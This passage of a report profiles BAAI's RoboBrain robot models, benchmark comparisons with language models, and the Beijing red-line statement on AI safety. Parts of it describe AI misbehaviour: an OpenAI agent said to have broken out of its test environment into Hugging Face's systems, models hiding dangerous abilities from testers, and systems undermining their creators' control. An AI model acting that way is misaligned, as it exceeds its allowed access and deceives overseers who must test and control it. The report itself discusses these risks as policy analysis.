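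The *RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report* (2025) followed in July. It describes versions of the model with 7 and 32 billion parameters, built on Qwen2.5-VL. The new model also accepts several camera views and a written map of the objects in a room, and it can reason in text before it answers. Training began with 4.8 million general examples and continued with 224,000 about robots and physical scenes. The team then used 195,000 examples with written reasoning and 45,000 for reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers.

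| Test | RoboBrain 2.0 (32B) | Best model from another laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| RoboSpatial (spatial reasoning for robots) | 72.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9 |
| RefSpatial-Bench (pointing to a described object or spot) | 54.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.2 |
| Where2Place (choosing where to put things) | 73.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 42.4 |
| Multi-robot planning | 80.3 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B 74.7 |
| EgoPlan2 (planning daily activities) | 57.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B 56.3 |
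| RoboBench (planning) | 68.3 | Claude Sonnet 4 70.2 |
| VSI-Bench (visual-spatial reasoning) | 42.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.8 |

RoboBrain 2.0 was clearly better than much larger general models at pointing to the right place. The planning results are less impressive. BAAI generated training examples for multi-robot planning in homes, supermarkets and restaurants, the same three settings as in the test, and on RoboBench the 7-billion-parameter version beat the larger one with a score of 72.2. All these tests measure how well a model answers questions about scenes, not whether a robot completes a movement. The team said its next step was to build such models into VLA systems, so BAAI was planning to improve VLA a year before Wang called it a stage to move beyond.

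*RoboBrain 2.5* (January 2026) fixed two weaknesses. Earlier versions marked points on a flat image, which did not give the depth needed to follow an instruction such as holding a watering can 1 to 5 centimetres above each flower. The new version adds depth to every point, so it can draw paths in three dimensions. It also estimates how far a task has progressed by comparing two moments. Progress is measured as a share of what remained, so a move from 40 to 70 per cent complete scores 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. A setback is measured as a share of what the robot had achieved, so a slip from 40 to 10 per cent scores −0.3 ÷ 0.4 = −0.75.

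A robot can use these scores as rewards when it learns by trial and error. To stop it from exploiting mistaken scores, the system measures progress from both the start and the goal, and gives a reading less weight when the two disagree. The model, which learned from about 12.4 million examples, can judge whether an action worked. This is one half of the loop Wang describes, the other being to predict the result beforehand.

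### Orca and Physis

BAAI announced two models for that second half on 12 June 2026. 钛媒体 describes Physis-v0.1 as a general base model that converts video, images with depth, 3D point clouds, and force and touch readings into tokens representing physical states. It then predicts the next state instead of the next frame. RoboBrain Orca is the version for robots, intended for long spells of work in warehouses and hotels. It is supposed to produce reasoning in words, a picture of what will happen and a decision about how to move, all from the same internal state.

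These descriptions come from a launch, and Beijing Daily's report of it gave no parameter count, training set or test score for either model. The RoboBrain reports had included such figures. BAAI's claim that Physis is the world's first general world base model is also doubtful, because *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats Nvidia's older Cosmos as a "world foundation model" that has learned general patterns of how objects move and interact. Wang could reply that Cosmos should be classed as a video generator, but then Physis would be first only by his definition.

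### What other laboratories' robots can do

The strongest evidence against Wang's conclusion came in the autumn, from language models that nobody had designed as robot brains. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only its notes and code. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart.

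Handling new scenes after little practice is close to what Wang means by generalisation. In 90 attempts, the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. The test was also a simulation, which is easier to reset and more forgiving than a real kitchen.

Tests on real robots show similar results. The company XDOF tested models on a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 per cent. The newer model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed before. It also improved at pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach and at tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. Both tasks depend on predicting an action's effects, which Wang says language-centred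 models do not understand. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index that combines several robot benchmarks, now ranks language models first and second, ahead of every model built specifically for robots.

How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that earlier models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for movement. Robots are also still slow, and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved, according to Playground. Wang's complaint about the reaction time of VLA models applies at least as much to the largest language models.

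VLA models have improved as well. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest VLA model as its most capable yet. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks and reported success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher, in relative terms, than its previous model's. 智东西 reports gains from 0 to 93 per cent for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0 to 52 for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These tasks vary widely, whereas Wang associates VLA models with single tasks.

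The best-known figure is a 96 per cent success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid picked metal brackets from bins and put them in order. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that two models shared the work, one following the overall job and the other moving the arms, and that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, their duration or the speed of the line. This is a single repetitive job in a controlled setting, the kind of work Wang expects VLA models to do well. A failure rate of one in 25 could still be too high for a factory.

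Training by demonstration also gives Wang some support. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that people guide a robot through a task hundreds of times before the robot can do it alone. The roboticist had thought that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but robots from the company Physical Intelligence learned to do both from video alone. That weakens the case for feeding force and touch into a base model, as Physis does.

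On this evidence, Wang is right that robots must predict the results of their actions and that most still generalise badly, but his case for a new kind of base model has weakened since he made it. GPT-6.2 Astra, a language model, may well have learned some kind of world model. If so, prediction matters as much as Wang says, and ordinary large-scale training can teach a good deal of it. Given the failures with dishes and laundry, a model that predicts physical contact better could still be useful. To show that Orca is that model, BAAI would have to run it on the same tests.

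### Wang's forecasts

Wang told 36Kr that VLA is for the present and world models are for the future. He expects robots to start with narrow commercial jobs such as sorting, packing, labeling, closing lids and hotel service, and to collect data as they work. He thinks a world model that serves as a true robot brain may take three years or longer, which means mid-2029 at the earliest. He also told Beijing Daily that world models, especially general base models like those BAAI is building, could become a major technological disruption and a new research paradigm within five to ten years (2031 to 2036). He places the field roughly where deep learning was in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT.

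Wang considers data the main obstacle, because recordings of real physical interaction are scarce and scattered among organisations that do not pool them. BAAI's trends report presents synthetic data as an answer to the shortage, but Wang doubts that a model can learn real physics mainly from simulations, because people build them and they may not be accurate enough. He would mix simulated data with video, robot recordings and scientific data, but says nobody yet knows the right proportions.

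In the nearer term, the trends report predicted that humanoids would begin moving from laboratories into controlled industrial settings in 2026, and the Mercedes-Benz trial fits that prediction well. The report also forecast teams of AI agents that communicate through shared standards, "AI scientists" that propose and run experiments, consumer apps that combine many services, and companies that demand clearer returns on their spending. Several of these were already under way in January, so they were fairly safe predictions.

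Wang's longer forecasts are riskier, because robots may become useful before world models do. Playground calculates that, if progress continues at the pace since September, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 per task. That estimate extrapolates from only three months, but if it is even roughly right, language models will be running capable robots well before Wang's earliest date for a world model that can do the same.

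## The Beijing statement on AI red lines and BAAI's safety work

In March 2024, soon after he became president of BAAI, Wang signed a statement calling for international limits on what AI systems may do. The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Four people started the series near Oxford in October 2023: the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua University. BAAI was the local partner for the second meeting, in Beijing.

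### The meeting and its signatories

The group met on 10 and 11 March at the Aman Summer Palace in Beijing. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names the host as the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the safety research organisation FAR.AI. On the first day the participants presented research, discussed regulation and agreed on a text. On the second day they took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the model developer 01.AI. The organisers say the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but do not name the officials or report any promises from them.

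IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories, including Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. The three listed under BAAI are Wang, chairman Huang Tiejun and founding chairman Zhang Hongjiang. Two others, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, came from companies that build large models. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, wrote in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* that those two were notable because neither had previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI. It added that the statement did not commit their companies to anything.

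The partnership with BAAI was probably not Wang's idea. He had only just arrived, while Zhang Hongjiang had already signed the Oxford statement. In their account, the organisers name Zhang and Huang among the leading participants, but not Wang. Still, Wang signed the Beijing statement himself, and he signed another statement six months later.

### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". It proposes five limits, as the start of a longer list:

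| Red line | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | No AI should be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance |
| Power seeking | No AI should act to increase its power and influence unduly |
| Weapon development | No AI should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
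| Cyberattacks | No AI should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm |
| Deception | No AI should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross the other four lines |

Three of the red lines, on replication, cyberattacks and deception, limit what a system is able to do, which is stricter than limiting its behaviour. A model that could run a damaging cyberattack crosses the red line even if it refuses every request to do so. The difference matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing.

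The red line on deception helps keep tests for the other four reliable, because finding no dangerous ability is weak evidence if the model can hide it from its testers.

Much of the wording would need work before a regulator could use it. The signatories gave no figures for "unduly", "substantially" or "serious". The red line on replication requires both approval and assistance, but an engineer who tells an AI agent to train a better model and then leaves it to work alone has clearly approved the work and only arguably assisted with it.

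### Registration, audits and proof of safety

The signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above unspecified levels of computing power or capability. Registration would show each government what the most advanced AI in its territory could do, and give it "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Domestic regulators would check individual models, while an international audit would determine whether each country's regulations met a common standard. Access to global markets would depend on the result of the audit.

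Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line, for example with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These methods vary greatly in strength. If testers try ten thousand ways to get a model to help with a nerve agent and all of them fail, they have shown only that those ten thousand don't work. A proof would have to cover every possible attempt, and in 2024 nobody could write one for a large neural network.

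The signatories also called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Later the same month, one signatory, Zhang Hongjiang, publicly supported a lower minimum of 10 or 15 per cent, as Concordia AI noted.

### Venice, Shanghai and London

Wang also signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from its meeting in Venice on 5 to 8 September 2024. Zhang Hongjiang signed too, but Huang did not. The statement set out in more detail how the red lines might work.

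Its main addition was the early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below it would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it. The signatories said that testing alone gives only a coarse picture of a model, which partly addresses the difficulty with proof in the Beijing text. They also wanted monitoring to continue after release.

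The other additions proposed that national safety authorities agree on incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans through a new international body. They also proposed that independently funded researchers develop ways for one country to check another's claims about its AI, possibly including mechanisms built into the chips. The signatories asked states to keep safety cooperation separate from their wider competition over AI. Just over six months later, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List.

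Neither Wang nor anyone else from BAAI is among the 32 signatories of the July 2025 Shanghai statement. That statement went further than the earlier two, saying that some AI systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. There is no reason to read Wang's absence as disagreement, since the local partners that time were two Shanghai institutes, and several of their researchers signed.

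It is not established whether Wang signed the fifth statement, issued in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders of the series and mentions "numerous other prominent AI researchers". It would therefore be wrong to credit him with the statement or hold him to it.

### Wang, Huang and Zhang on AI risk

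Few of Wang's own statements about AI risk are on record. In 2026 he recalled that he had moved to BAAI partly to help make sure that AI did good, and that June he warned that a robot unable to tell reality from fantasy would be dangerous. The first is a general aim and the second is an argument for better world models, so neither shows how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, whether he expects AI to escape human control, or whether he thinks some models are too dangerous to release openly. His two signatures show that he was willing to endorse a text that treats such risks as serious, but it would be a mistake to infer his other views from his colleagues' opinions.

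Huang has discussed the subject for more than a decade. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay reviewing his statements, begins with a 2015 article in which he imagined a machine "superbrain" and admitted that it might be an angel or a devil. In a 2021 paper, he and six colleagues traced the risks of general AI to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable machine consciousness. The essay criticizes the paper as muddled. For example, the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms for giving machines human values, but a paragraph later calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only copying a whole human brain would work.

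In 2023 Huang signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Two years later he preferred speeding up work on defences to slowing down work on capabilities. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubted that this would happen.

Zhang Hongjiang has become more worried. In September 2026 he told the business outlet Yicai that he feared AI had already crossed some of the Beijing red lines (*专访张宏江*, 2026). He was referring to an OpenAI agent that had broken out of its test environment in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The damage concerned him less than the fact that nobody had designed the agent to do harm. He fears unintended harm more than misuse or malicious design, because such a system can plan its own actions without recognising their danger.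 He also said that national interests should give way when human survival is at stake, and that AI is harder to police than nuclear weapons. Satellites and seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but software leaves no such traces, and many competing companies develop it.

### BAAI's safety work

BAAI's most visible safety work has been bringing people together. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), looked for Chinese organisations that could work with the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It recommended BAAI only for international cooperation, citing its role in IDAIS and the safety forums at two successive annual conferences, where the speakers included Russell and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. The study acknowledged some technical work at BAAI but judged cooperation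 to be BAAI's most significant contribution.

Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of modern cryptography, spoke at the opening of BAAI's conference in June 2026. According to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026), he said that AI could help test and validate cryptographic systems. This is a different subject from keeping AI itself under control.

BAAI is also a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which eight Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 during the AI summit in Paris. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists the others, among them Tsinghua, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it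 mainly represented China abroad and advised the government, and showed few signs of testing models itself. Membership therefore lets BAAI take part in international discussions but does not subject its models to inspection. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and Tsinghua people are prominent among its experts.

Some members do test models themselves. Singer and his co-authors name BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the government think tank CAICT as the three that have done substantial work of this kind. The three groups' tests range from whether a model produces text that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image to whether it could give advice on making dangerous chemicals. Only tests of the second kind relate to the red lines. Singer and his co-authors add that the nature and quality of the tests are sometimes unclear.

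In its trends report for 2026, BAAI warned that it expected security risks to shift from obvious errors to subtler manipulation and deception, Zhang reported for TMTPost that January. BAAI recommended work on interpretability, meaning methods for finding out how a model reaches its answers, and on defences that adapt to new threats. The warning is close to the concern behind the red line on deception. However, it came from the institute, and Wang's accompanying remarks were about world models.

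The IAPS judgement was reasonable when the study appeared, after Venice and before the association launched. The essay on Chinese scientists also supports it, concluding that BAAI "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research" despite Huang's calls for more. By contrast, the essay describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as one of the most active safety research organisations in China, responsible for much of the country's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

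BAAI did most for international cooperation in 2024, when it helped bring Hinton and Bengio together with Chinese officials and three of its own people signed the resulting statement, which was not binding. Its leading role has since weakened. Shanghai institutes took over as Chinese partners for the 2025 dialogue, an Oxford University group co-hosted the 2026 one, and Tsinghua is at the centre of the association.

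### Open release and the red lines

By signing the statement, Wang endorsed government controls on the distribution of dangerous models. This is in tension with BAAI's practice of releasing its models for free, because neither BAAI nor any government can recall copies of a model once its weights are published.

The later IDAIS statement from London, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is blunter about this than the two that Wang signed. It describes open releases of the most advanced models as "irreversible". It asks governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. It says the safeguards on open models are fragile and that people routinely bypass them. One of the few remedies it offers is to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the data before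 training.

Outsiders can examine an open model, but only after its release, when a bad result can no longer stop it from spreading. A university laboratory can probe Emu3.5 without BAAI's permission, which it cannot do with a model that a company keeps on its own servers. This access is the usual reason given for thinking that openness makes models safer. Zhang Hongjiang made this argument in March 2024, when he said that open development made verification and review easier, though he also wanted every future model to undergo safety certification. By 2026 he was stressing that open models carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones because they are easy to fine-tune. The Venice signatories' approach to outside scrutiny was to give independent auditors access to a developer's staff, systems and records before release.

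Whether any of this applies to BAAI depends on what its models can do. Emu3.5 draws and edits pictures, and RoboBrain plans tasks for robots. Neither could plausibly copy itself across the internet or shut down a power grid. Both also build on Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights were already public, so anyone looking for dangerous knowledge in text could use Qwen directly. BAAI could not have filtered the text the Qwen models learned from, because Alibaba had trained them before BAAI received them. Under the Venice scheme, BAAI's models would probably fall below the early-warning thresholds and need only limited testing. The red lines matter far more for large open language models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, is not on any of the first four IDAIS lists.

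Of BAAI's models, a published test against the red line on weapons would be most useful for OpenComplex2, its life-sciences model. Even a small specialised biological model can raise the question of weapons, and the London signatories singled out such models as a growing concern. This does not mean that OpenComplex2 is dangerous.

Even limited testing has to be done, and the Beijing text requires the developer to show the result. The scores BAAI highlights for Emu3.5 and RoboBrain 2.0 measure image quality and the accuracy of answers about physical scenes, so they are not evidence on the red lines. BAAI is well placed to produce that evidence because it already runs the FlagEval test suite and has experience with safety evaluations.

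The spending target is harder to assess. If the directory LabIndex's unsourced estimate of BAAI's budget is right, and nearly all of it goes on AI research, a third would be roughly 1 to 1.7 billion yuan a year. That would pay for a very large safety programme, which is hard to reconcile with the description of BAAI as a minor producer of safety research. Only a breakdown of the institute's accounts could show whether it meets the target.

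The five red lines, which concern weapons, hacking and loss of control, also leave out physical accidents, the danger closest to BAAI's current work. A household robot that mishandles a full teapot can scald a child without crossing any of them.
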